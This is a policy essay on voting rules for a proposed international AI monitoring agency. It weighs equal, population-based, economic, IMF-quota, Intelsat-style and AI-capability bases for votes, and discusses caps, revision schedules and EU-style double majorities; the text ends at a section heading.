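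The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the case for wider participation from a different position. Many of its contributors are from Chinese companies and institutes, including Alibaba and Tencent. It recommends a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. A UN-centred system would also suit China, which has more support there on AI than the United States does, at least judging by the 117–2 vote on the scientific panel.

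*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) gives a more practical argument against the view that countries unable to build advanced AI are irrelevant to governing it. It argues that excluding them would anger influential groups in rich countries, many of which have large immigrant communities. This is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, and the paper gives no data to support it.

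### The case for control by the leading AI states

Defenders of a small board can appeal to the costs of inspection, to expertise, and to the power to make an agreement work.

American and Chinese companies would have to open their data centres, risk losing secrets, and sometimes cancel projects worth billions of dollars. It seems unfair for 190 governments that give up nothing to vote for those sacrifices. This burden entitles the two countries to fair treatment but not to control of the agency, just as paying the most tax does not entitle someone to run the tax office. The agency could reduce the unfairness by giving them a right to answer accusations, a say over which inspectors enter, and strict rules on confidentiality.

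Expertise is a better reason to hire people than to give their governments votes. Most people who understand frontier models work for a few companies, and the agency will need some of them on its staff. The board's hardest questions, however, are only partly technical. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk the world should accept in return for faster medical research.

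The argument from power is much harder to answer. If the United States and China don't cooperate, inspectors can't reach most of the world's AI chips, and the agency provides little benefit to anyone. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, such an agency would have a weak claim to rule, however fairly it distributed votes. A board that gives the two countries more than their share of votes could have a stronger claim if no other kind of board would work.

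Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from those that act outside one. This applies fairly well to AI, since Kenya, for example, now has no vote on what American or Chinese companies train, and an agency would give it some protection even if it had no vote there either. MacAskill's plan relies on a similar assumption.

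But the argument supports only as much inequality as the leading states need to take part, and they have a motive to exaggerate that amount by threatening to stay out. It also doesn't establish how long the inequality should last. Comparative benefit depends on the available alternatives, so an unequal board that was justified in an emergency could lose its justification once a fairer one became possible.

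### Would the leading states be regulating themselves?

Critics of a small board can say that its members would be judging their own companies. This objection is right if one country controls the board. It is only partly right if two rivals such as the United States and China share control, because each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations, such as a secret training run.

If the data centre in the earlier case of 2.5 million unexplained chip-hours were American, the United States could refuse an inspection under a consensus rule like MIRI's. The draft's on-site inspectors don't help when the dispute is about an undeclared run.

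The board needs members besides the United States and China so that somebody other than the suspect and its rival can decide on inspections. If these two were the only members and neither could vote in its own case, China alone would decide when to inspect American data centres, and the United States alone would decide when to inspect Chinese ones. Each would probably use that power to retaliate or to look for secrets. This is a practical reason for a wider board, and it holds even if one rejects the all-affected principle.

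Rivalry also provides no protection where the two countries want the same thing. Both might prefer training limits that are high enough for their own companies and low enough to stop newcomers. They might also accept a level of risk that most other countries would reject, since their companies would collect most of the profits. Neither would have much reason to object, and nobody else would be on the board to do so. The self-regulation charge is therefore stronger against the board's rule-making than against its ability to catch cheats.

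The board's members might also protect their allies. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1990s repeatedly relaxed its enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. They count this as a failure of integrity. They also note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. An AI board could likewise be highly accountable to the United States and China while doing little for anyone else.

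A broader board would not necessarily be more legitimate. The UN Commission on Human Rights had 53 members from every region and still lost its credibility because its members included notorious human rights abusers and Libya chaired it in 2003. A broad AI board could include many governments that depend on the United States or China, or that want to protect their own AI projects.

Observers can at least check for favouritism by comparing where the agency inspects with where the chips are. If inspections were distributed in proportion to chips, roughly four in five would take place in the United States and China. An agency that claimed to monitor frontier AI but made most of its visits to Brazil, India and the Gulf would fail this test, whatever its charter said about equal treatment.

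A council of only the United States and China would have a fairly weak claim to legitimacy. It might be justified for a while if the danger were urgent and no wider agreement were available. But Buchanan and Keohane allow that kind of exception for institutions willing to correct themselves, so the charter would need to give other countries a way to gain real votes that the United States and China could not block indefinitely. A larger board would have a much better claim if the two countries had substantial influence on it but could not decide their own cases.

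### Objections to votes by population or economic size

If AI capability shouldn't decide who controls the board, the usual alternatives are population and economic output. The objections below would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure them.

**Governments would cast the votes.** This makes population weighting less democratic than it sounds. China's government would cast 17% of the votes, about 33 times its share in the General Assembly, on behalf of citizens who can't remove it. If an undemocratic government can't give an institution legitimacy by consenting to it, as Buchanan and Keohane argue, it is hard to see how it could do so by casting more than a billion people's votes.

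Every other voting system also gives power to undemocratic governments. Equal voting gives each of them a vote, and votes by AI capability would make China the second most powerful member. But population weighting can increase such a government's power far more than equal voting does. A better argument for population weighting is that people under undemocratic governments still have interests, and not counting them would leave them with no representation. Their rulers may represent them badly on free speech but much less badly on the risk of a catastrophe that would kill the rulers too.

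Some would solve the problem by letting citizens elect delegates directly. But as Buchanan and Keohane point out, a democracy worth having also needs a free press and an active civil society. China is unlikely to allow a free campaign for seats on an agency that inspects its data centres. For now, population weighting makes sense as a rough measure of how many people bear the risk, but it shouldn't be described as giving those people a vote.

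Weighting votes by economic size favours rich countries. The United States' share of world output is about six times its share of world population, and it already has more ways than most countries to get what it wants. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) studies more than 60 international organisations going back to 1920 and finds that where votes have a fixed price, richer countries accumulate more power, because the price is lower relative to their economies.

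Defenders of economic weighting can reply that large economies pay most of the costs and that their markets make trade penalties effective. The first argument is weak here because a monitoring agency is cheap compared with a development bank or an AI laboratory, and a charter could set contributions by national income without tying votes to them. The second is stronger because a ban on AI imports would achieve little if the biggest buyers ignored it. That is a good reason to want large economies on the board, but it doesn't show that a rich person's safety matters more than a poor person's. Economic weighting is therefore easier to defend as a concession to power than as a principle of fairness.

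Small states could be ignored if votes were weighted by population or economic output. China and India would together have almost 35% of the votes by population, and the United States and China would have about 42% by output. The Netherlands, on which the chip industry depends, would have well under 1% by population, and dozens of smaller countries would never change a result.

A charter can soften this by giving every member some equal votes or by requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of weighted votes. Treaties often contain other protections, such as vetoes and exit clauses. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, these are more common where members differ more in power, and treaties seem to use one in place of the other. Exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity and in 57% of those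 that allow majority decisions with one vote per state.

Being able to leave the agency would do little to protect a small country. If it left, it would still face whatever AI the large countries built, and it might become an attractive place to hide a data centre. A vote that could sometimes change the outcome would help it more, and so would a rule requiring the board to answer its objections in writing.

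### Whether voting rules change what people accept

Whether people would believe that a board had the right to rule is an empirical question, separate from whether it would have that right. The evidence suggests that voting rules affect this belief less than diplomats tend to assume.

Dellmuth and colleagues ran an online experiment in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a short, favourable description of an international organisation, and a control group read no description. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Each person did this for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. The table gives the average effect of each description across all three.

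| Quality described | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Good for democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, and an equal say had the smallest. Its effect was about half as large as the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. When the researchers looked at security, climate and economic policy separately, an equal say had no significant effect in any of them, although the smaller samples made effects harder to detect.

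The result may understate the harm from unequal votes. People tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good news, and the experiment gave them only good news. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's earlier finding that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. That is closer to the case of an AI board with American and Chinese vetoes.

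Governments might care more about votes than the public does. Tallberg and Verhaegen tested this in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*. Between October 2017 and August 2019, they interviewed 722 politicians, officials, business leaders, journalists, academics and activists in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in eight institutions on a four-point scale.

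If having a voice in an institution mattered most, elites in well-represented countries should have had more confidence in it. The data fitted this pattern well for the International Criminal Court, moderately for four institutions including the IMF, and poorly for the Security Council, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. For the IMF, the UN climate convention and the Security Council, the researchers also asked how much influence each person thought their own state had. Confidence was predicted by satisfaction with the institution's democracy, effectiveness and fairness, but not by this perceived influence.

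This is encouraging for an agency that can't give everyone the votes they want. But it is a correlation, and people may call an institution fair because they already like it. Elites may also consider how votes are shared when they judge fairness. The researchers measured perceived influence only for institutions that don't send inspectors into a country's most valuable companies.

National interest becomes much more visible when people choose between designs. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera report a 2019 experiment in which 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States chose between versions of the UN. The versions differed in nine features, including vetoes, the distribution of votes and the share of votes needed for a decision. Respondents' preferences depended partly on whether their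 country would gain or lose influence.

*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, gives the directions of the results but not the effect sizes. Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their countries' vetoes, while those elsewhere disliked the present arrangement. Yet both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries, and on average people didn't want to abolish vetoes altogether. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that accepted them voluntarily. Many people apparently prefer a strong institution with privileged members to a weak one.

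Later experiments by Ghassim, conducted in 2021 with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, may explain why a fair voting rule is still worth having. They tested attitudes to the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Hearing about reforms didn't by itself raise support for these bodies, but it generally cancelled out the effect of attacks by governments and protesters. An AI board will face such attacks the first time it finds a popular government in breach, and a voting rule that looked fair would make it easier to defend.

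None of these experiments concerns AI. The closest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. They did not vary who would vote in an international body, and no published experiment on AI seems to have done so.

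The preference for safety over innovation was 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were roughly 3 points each. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers, some of whom an agency would need to hire. They rated how much they would trust various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The European Union averaged 1.98 and the UN 1.74, while the American and Chinese governments scored relatively low. This counts slightly against the legitimacy of a board run by those two governments, though the answers predate the present generation of AI.

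In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An agency would depend most on the United States and China, whose citizens seem least interested in having one.

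## Choosing the basis for votes: population, economic size or AI capability

If diplomats agreed to base votes on AI capability, they would still have to decide how to measure it, and that decision can change a country's share of the votes as much as the choice of basis does. The table applies several measures to the United States and China. The quota shares come from *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), a study of the IMF. The rest follow from the figures given earlier, except the last row, which assumes that only these two countries have frontier AI developers.

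| What the agency counts | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| States (193 members) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| People | 4.2% | 17.0% | 78.8% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 25.7% | 16.7% | 57.5% |
| IMF quota, as the formula calculates it | 14.8% | 14.6% | 70.6% |
| IMF quota, as it actually stands | 17.4% | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| AI chips located in the country | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
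| Notable AI models built in 2025 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Countries with a frontier developer | 50% | 50% | 0% |

### One vote per state

Equal voting requires no data except a list of members. Small states gain most from it, since Nauru would have the same vote as India. Equal voting is also the usual practice. In a count of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War, cited by Forethought, about 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity, both normally with equal votes. About 20% used weighted votes.

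A country can manipulate equal voting by adding states it controls. The Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the UN from 1945, because Ukraine and Belarus joined as separate members while Moscow controlled both. An AI agency would have to decide whether the European Union joins as one member or as 27. A large country could also win small countries' votes with aid, which is cheaper than changing its own population or economy.

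Equal voting shares never need updating with new data, but the gap between states' shares of the votes and their shares of the AI industry can keep widening. Powerful states have usually protected themselves by limiting what the votes can do. According to Forethought, they expected to lose votes in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. That would not work for an agency that is supposed to vote on sending inspectors into buildings, because its decisions would have to be binding.

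### Population and Penrose's square root

Allocating votes by population would favour India and China most. The Council of the European Union uses a similar system, in which most decisions need the support of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's people and at least 55% of its member states.

Population is probably the hardest of the five bases to manipulate. A government could inflate its census, but it can't quickly increase its actual population by much. Governments would still disagree about whom to count, such as whether Gulf states may include the migrant workers who make up much of their population, or whether China may include Taiwan's 23 million people. Population shares change slowly, so revising them every five or ten years would be enough.

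A bigger question is whether to use raw population or its square root. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued for the square root in the 1940s. His aim was to give every citizen the same chance of affecting the result, wherever they live, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a country has *n* citizens, that each supports or opposes a proposal independently with a probability of one half, and that the government votes with the majority.
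2. One citizen changes the government's vote only if all the others are evenly split. For large *n*, the probability of this is about √(2/π*n*), which is 8% with 100 citizens and 0.8% with 10,000. A hundred times as many people means a tenth of the chance.
3. A citizen's influence on the agency is this chance multiplied by the chance that the country's vote changes the agency's decision, which is the country's voting power.
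4. The first chance falls with the square root of population. To keep a citizen's influence the same everywhere, the country's voting power must therefore rise with the square root of population.
5. If voting power is roughly proportional to vote share, each country should get votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

The argument for allocating votes by the square root of population is that votes proportional to population give large countries too much power, because a citizen's chance of tipping the national vote falls more slowly than the population grows. Under the square-root rule, China would get about twice as many votes as the United States, since it has about four times as many people. A country with 400 million people would have 20 times the votes of a country with 1 million, instead of 400 times.

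The last step can go wrong. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had votes in the EU's predecessor but could never change a result (Petróczy, 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The first step's assumption that people vote as if tossing coins is a more serious weakness, because people in the same country share news, laws and employers, so their opinions are not independent.

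Petróczy reviews work that drops that assumption. If everyone in a country has the same interests, votes must be proportional to population to maximise total welfare, but equal for every country to equalise each person's expected gain. Later work on individual influence found that the fair weighting is again proportional to population when countries are realistically polarised against one another.

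AI seems to involve strong national interests, because whole countries stand to gain or lose from a training limit, depending on whether they have an AI industry. Penrose's argument therefore gives weak support for square-root votes in a monitoring agency. The rule might still be a reasonable compromise, because it falls between equal votes and votes by raw population, but negotiators should defend it as a compromise and not as a mathematical result.

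### Economic size

If votes are based on economic output, the choice of exchange rate affects how much they favour rich countries. Market rates convert each country's output into dollars at the price traders pay for its currency. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates adjust for local prices. If a haircut costs $30 in New York and $5 in Nairobi, the Nairobi haircut adds $5 to output at market rates and about $30 at PPP.

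Measuring output at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of market exchange rates makes poorer economies look larger. Colodenco and colleagues find that output is higher at PPP in 142 of the IMF's 190 members, and that the median ratio of PPP to market-rate output is 1.44. China's economy is larger than that of the United States at PPP but smaller at market rates.

GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) is a better guide to how much a country produces than GDP at market exchange rates, and it is steadier. A currency crisis can sharply cut a country's GDP at market rates even if its factories make as much as before. But foreign suppliers sell chips at market prices, and market rates better fit the best argument for economic weighting, which is that large markets make trade penalties effective. Averaging GDP over three years, as the IMF does, would reduce the effect of currency swings.

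Governments can exaggerate their growth figures. A charter could discourage this by using the same figures to set each member's dues, so that a government claiming a bigger economy would also pay more. Recalculating shares of output every two or three years would account for changes, which can reach several percentage points in a decade.

### Inside the IMF's quota formula

The IMF is the main organisation that links votes to economic size. It assigns each member a quota, which determines how much the member pays in, guides how much it can borrow, sets its share of any new reserve assets the IMF creates, and supplies most of its votes. The formula dates from 2008:

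**Calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95**

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. The IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The formula uses a three-year average of GDP that combines output at market exchange rates (60%) with output at purchasing power parity, or PPP (40%). Since GDP has half the total weight, before compression market output accounts for 30% of the formula and PPP output for 20%.

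Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, averaged over five years. It favours countries that a lot of trade and money passes through. A component that crosses one border, goes into a phone and then crosses another counts more than once. Colodenco and colleagues argue that this double counting biases the formula towards advanced economies. Strictly applying the formula would raise Luxembourg's quota share by 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia's by 0.37, although Indonesia has over 400 times as many people.

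Variability measures how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate around their trend over 13 years. The formula includes it because a country with unstable income is more likely to need a loan. It makes up 21% of sub-Saharan Africa's calculated share before compression, well above its 15% weight. Reserves are the country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over a year.

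The exponent of 0.95 is a damping factor that narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted total is 1,000 times another's, its calculated share will be only about 708 times as large (1,000^0.95). Changing the exponent could produce any of the rules discussed above. An exponent of 1 makes shares proportional to size, 0.5 gives Penrose's square-root rule, and 0 gives every member an equal share.

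Most of the variables in the IMF's quota formula would be out of place in an AI agency. The formula includes openness, variability and reserves because the IMF lends money, but these are irrelevant to inspecting data centres. The IMF's experience also suggests keeping votes separate from other benefits. A country's quota affects both its loans and its votes, so countries have to negotiate over both at once, which makes any change harder to settle.

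Each IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, in addition to the votes based on its quota. Basic votes were 11.3% of the total when the IMF began and about 16% in the late 1950s, after many new members had joined. By 2008 they had fallen to about 2%, because the number per member had stayed fixed while quotas grew. A reform then raised them to 5.502%. They make little difference to the United States, which has 17.4% of quotas and 16.5% of votes, but they raise Namibia's share from 0.04% of quotas to 0.07% of votes.

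### Why IMF quotas fall behind

The IMF's quota formula only guides negotiations. According to Colodenco and colleagues, the founders in 1944 first agreed politically on the shares of the major economies and then chose variables and weights that would produce them. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, and nine of its 16 completed reviews led to an increase. But on average, about 70% of each increase went to members in proportion to their existing quotas, and that portion did not change their shares.

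The actual shares still date from a review that ended in 2010. In December 2023, members agreed to raise all quotas by 50% without changing anyone's share. Even this increase still needed approval from the US Congress in April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). A month later, the IMF published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), a paper on giving members more time to consent.

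China's quota share is 6.4%, less than half of the 14.6% that the formula gives it. Japan has slightly more votes than China, though its economy is about a fifth as large at purchasing power parity. If quotas strictly followed the formula, China would have 13.8% of the votes and the United States just under 14%, so the United States would lose its veto over major decisions, including changes to quotas. The economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, writes that countries with veto power use it to keep that power.

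The change that the United States is blocking would leave the poorest countries, as a group, with a smaller share of the votes. Under the current formula, the poorest quarter of members would together lose 0.59 percentage points, and sub-Saharan Africa would lose 0.80. Almost all the gain for developing countries would go to China and the rest of Asia, because an up-to-date economic formula moves votes to countries that have grown, which usually aren't the poorest.

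Colodenco and colleagues propose replacement formulas that would raise GDP's weight to 85%. They consider only formulas that preserve the American and European vetoes and don't give China one. This may be realistic, but it repeats the 1944 method of choosing a formula to produce a result already considered acceptable.

IMF members had asked for options by June 2025, including a new quota formula. In April 2026 the IMF published the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, which record that views differ on whether the 2008 formula still meets its own criteria and that members have agreed to work on a new one. The current review should end in 2028, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

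### Financial contribution and the case of Intelsat

Some organisations base votes on financial contributions. At ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, Europe contributes 45.6% and has the same share of the votes, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1% each. The World Bank bases most votes on members' shares of its capital. These shares tracked contributions fairly closely when the Bank was founded, but Forethought quotes the criticism that some major shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to what they pay.

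Allocating votes in proportion to contributions would suit a monitoring agency poorly because the votes would be cheap. If the agency cost $500 million a year, a government could get 10% of the votes for $50 million, about the price of 1,600 H100 chips in 2025. Governments could also argue over what counts as a contribution, such as the loan of an engineer or free use of a laboratory. Shares could change with every annual budget, and a country losing an argument could threaten to stop paying.

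Intelsat ran a global satellite communications network from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. Each member's votes and required investment depended on how much it used the satellites. There were no satellites to use at first, so the founders estimated use from international telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that this gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which increased the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

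The first agreement also protected the United States' majority as new members joined. Their combined share could not exceed 17%, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%. But the agreement was explicitly temporary, and MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States was willing to give up long-term influence for a quick start and control of the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build.

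In the negotiations over a permanent treaty, Kuwait's delegates objected that investment in proportion to use would give fewer than ten countries over two-thirds of the shares, according to the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The final text, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), kept the link to use but limited its effect. Every member had a minimum investment share, even if it never used the satellites. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess went to the others in equal parts. States also met in an assembly where each had one vote.

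The treaty counted international calls toward a country's votes but excluded most domestic services. It did count domestic calls that crossed the high seas, so calls to Hawaii added to the United States' votes.

By July 1996 the American investment share in Intelsat had fallen to 19%, still the largest of any member, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Intelsat had 139 member countries by then. The share could also rise. Aviation Week's undated report *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes an increase of about two points for the coming year.

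The United States went from a guaranteed majority to about a fifth of the votes in three decades, and after 1973 its share fell without anyone having to renegotiate the treaty. This worked partly because Intelsat could easily measure use, and members who wanted more votes had to pay for them. An AI monitoring agency would provide no comparable service. The nearest equivalent to use would be the amount of computing power it has to inspect in each country, which is a measure of AI capability.

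### AI capability

There are at least three ways to measure AI capability. Suppose an American company owns 100,000 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer, which trains a frontier model on them. Malaysia would get the votes if the agency counted chips by location, the United States if it counted them by owner, and China if it counted models.

Counting chips by location suits an agency that inspects buildings, because the host government has to let the inspectors in. It would favour countries with cheap power and foreign investment, such as some of the Gulf states. Counting chips by owner better reflects who controls the computing power. The choice currently makes little difference to the United States, because it leads by a wide margin on either measure.

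*Models built* is the measure closest to what people usually mean by AI capability, but it is the hardest to count fairly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats a country as having a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI law. France and Canada fall just short because external estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold.

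Schwab and colleagues designed this test to choose countries for a study, and it would be a strange way to allocate votes. If each country above the line had an equal share, one larger training run by Mistral could take France from no votes to a third of them. That would give France a strong reason to pay for the run and other governments a strong reason to dispute the estimate. Companies could also shift votes by moving their headquarters.

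Counting chips avoids such a sharp cut-off, but a country might inflate its count by reporting old or idle chips, or graphics cards that nobody uses for AI. It could also buy more chips. On the rough figures given earlier, one percentage point of the world's AI computing power would be around 200,000 H100 chips, or $6 billion at 2025 prices. That is a lot to pay for a vote, but the chips are valuable anyway, so a rich government might want to buy them and would gain the votes at no extra cost.

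Allocating votes by chip count would discourage countries from hiding chips, because they would lose votes by doing so. But a government planning a secret training run would be very unlikely to reveal it for another 1% of the vote.

Measures of AI capability also go out of date faster than those of any other basis, so delays in the data would matter more. The quota data that the IMF (2025) released in September ran only to 2023, and capability data with a similar delay would have missed the recent rise in the American share of new AI chips.

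There is no close precedent for allocating votes by technological capability. From the 1920s, organisations that managed trade in particular commodities allocated votes by members' imports and exports. Forethought attributes this to their narrow purpose and easily defined criteria. AI capability has no measure as simple as tonnes of exports. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, but each of them has only one vote.

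### A mixed formula

Since each basis leaves out something important, a charter could combine them:

**Vote share = a × population share + b × GDP share + c × equal share, where a + b + c = 1**

The equal share is one divided by the number of members. The population and GDP shares are fractions of the members' total, so they also depend on who joins. China has 16.7% of world output, but if every country except the United States joined, it would have 22.5% of the members' output and get more votes as a result.

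Each coefficient is the fraction of all votes that the agency gives out on that basis. The value of *a* determines how much weight a government gets for representing many people, *b* how much it gets for wealth and markets, and *c* how much protection small states get for being states. The moral arguments for each basis can narrow the range of its coefficient, but they don't determine an exact value.

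Moving 10% of the votes from GDP to population would reduce the United States' voting share by about 2.2 percentage points but barely change China's, because China's shares of world population and output are almost the same. Moving 10% from population to equal shares would reduce China's voting share by 1.7 points and the United States' by only 0.4. The United States would therefore want a high *b*, India a high *a* and small states a high *c*, while China would mainly want to keep *c* low.

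The IMF's system fits this pattern. It has no population term, the equal share *c* is about 0.055, and the remaining votes are based on quotas instead of GDP. Guerreschi's proposal to weight votes by population and GDP has no equal share, though negotiators could add one.

Negotiators could add a fourth term, *d*, for AI capability, and reduce the other three so that all four still add up to 1. For every 10% of the votes allocated by the location of chips, the United States would receive 7.2 percentage points and China about 1. The United States would gain far more from this term than from winning any argument over exchange rates. China would probably prefer to allocate these votes by number of models, which would give it 3.4 points.

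### Caps, floors and automatic revision

If the charter caps any one member's share of the votes, it must also specify how to redistribute the excess. MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, so applying Intelsat's cap of 40% would leave 12 percentage points to redistribute. If there were 20 other voting members, dividing the excess equally would give each of them 0.6 points, raising a country with 1% to 1.6%. Dividing it in proportion to their votes would raise the same country to only 1.25%. The proportional method could also push the second-largest member over the cap, and the agency would then have to repeat the calculation.

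A floor guarantees small members a minimum share. The equal term in the mixed formula already does this, as long as *c* is a percentage of all votes rather than a fixed number per member, as the IMF's basic votes used to be. Floors can add up, since 150 members with a minimum of 0.1% each would hold 15% between them.

Automatic revision means the agency recalculates the shares on a fixed date, using data sources named in the charter, and the new shares take effect without a vote. Members who wanted to postpone the change would need a majority, whereas at the IMF the members who want a change need one.

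Governments may insist on a limit to how much a country's share can change in one revision. The IMF's Diriyah principles, for example, call for avoiding "excessive change" in any single review. The limit matters less than how often shares are revised. China's actual quota share is 8.2 percentage points below the share calculated by the IMF's formula. If its share could rise by one point per review, closing the gap would take nine reviews, which would mean more than 40 years with a review every five years, or nine years with annual reviews.

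A leading AI state will judge automatic revision of voting shares by how it expects its own share to change. The United States accepted a declining share of Intelsat when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that it may be less willing to accept a similar arrangement for AI if it expects its lead to grow.

### Signs of a badly chosen basis

It is a warning sign when a member keeps its founding share long after the facts behind it have changed. The IMF at least makes this visible by publishing calculated shares that anyone can compare with the actual ones. Just 15 countries account for 70% of the total gap between the two. An AI agency could publish the same comparison every year, which would make it harder for members to present an outdated share as a technical result.

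Basing votes on economic size or AI capability would also cause constant disputes over data. Colodenco and colleagues want the IMF to leave 2020 and 2021 out of its GDP averages, because the pandemic hit developing economies harder. The request is reasonable, but every such choice shifts votes, so countries end up negotiating over each one. Disputes over chip counts would be much worse, since Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. If votes depended on that figure, the agency's statisticians could have more influence over the balance of power than its inspectors.

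The most worrying sign would be governments changing what they build, or how they label it, to gain votes. Intelsat put nobody in greater danger by counting calls to Hawaii as use, but a government that bought chips or paid for a frontier training run to increase its vote would add to the AI development the agency is meant to restrain. The charter could prevent this by counting only the chips a country had before negotiations began. But that would fix the shares at the founding, and judging by the recent record, they would be badly out of date within about two years.

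## Setting majorities and vetoes, with a worked example

Once an agency has settled its members' vote shares, it has to decide how large a majority each decision needs. With the same shares, this choice can produce a board that acts within days or one that hardly ever acts, and it can give a government an unintended veto.

### Simple majority, two-thirds and consensus

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half the votes. Under a two-thirds rule, any group with just over a third of the votes can block it. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects, so every member has a veto.

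The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off, according to Forethought's summary of their work. A higher threshold slows decisions because more states have to agree, but it makes it harder for a majority to exploit the states it outvotes.

However, a high threshold protects only minorities that prefer the existing rules. If the agency's limit on training runs is too loose and most members want to tighten it, a veto protects the companies that benefit from the loose limit. A minority that wants more inspections cannot use a veto to get them.

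The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries, requires unanimity and still sets policy quickly because its members mostly want the same things, which isn't true of the United States and China. Forethought also reports a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems. The rules may not be the whole cause, since states probably insist on consensus where they disagree most.

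### The EU's double majority

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU laws this way, according to its *Qualified majority*. These laws need the support of 55% of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must represent 65% of the EU's population. This stops many small countries from outvoting most of the EU's people and a few large ones from outvoting most of its governments.

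On its own, the population test would let countries with just over 35% of the EU's people block any law, and Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half. The EU therefore requires at least four states to block. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain this rule as a limit on large states joining together to stop proposals. If 24 states vote in favour and three against, the law passes whatever their populations. An AI agency could easily copy this rule. If blocking took at least three members, the United States could hold 25% of the votes without having a veto, whatever majority the agency required.

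The EU requires a larger share of states to agree, 72% (20 of 27), when a proposal comes from neither its executive (the European Commission) nor its foreign policy chief. A similar rule would suit an AI agency, which could make it easier to approve an inspection that its own technical staff request than one that a rival government requests.

In the EU Council, a minority too small to block a decision can still ask for a delay while the Council looks for a compromise. EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* calls this a *near blocking minority*. It needs 55% of the votes required to block, or about 19% of the EU's population. A few months' delay does little harm to most laws, but at a monitoring agency it could outlast the training run that inspectors wanted to see.

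The EU precedent does not extend to tax and security, which still require unanimity. Member governments kept their vetoes over security even though they share a parliament and a court. Inspections of frontier AI look more like security than ordinary market regulation.

### The Security Council's veto

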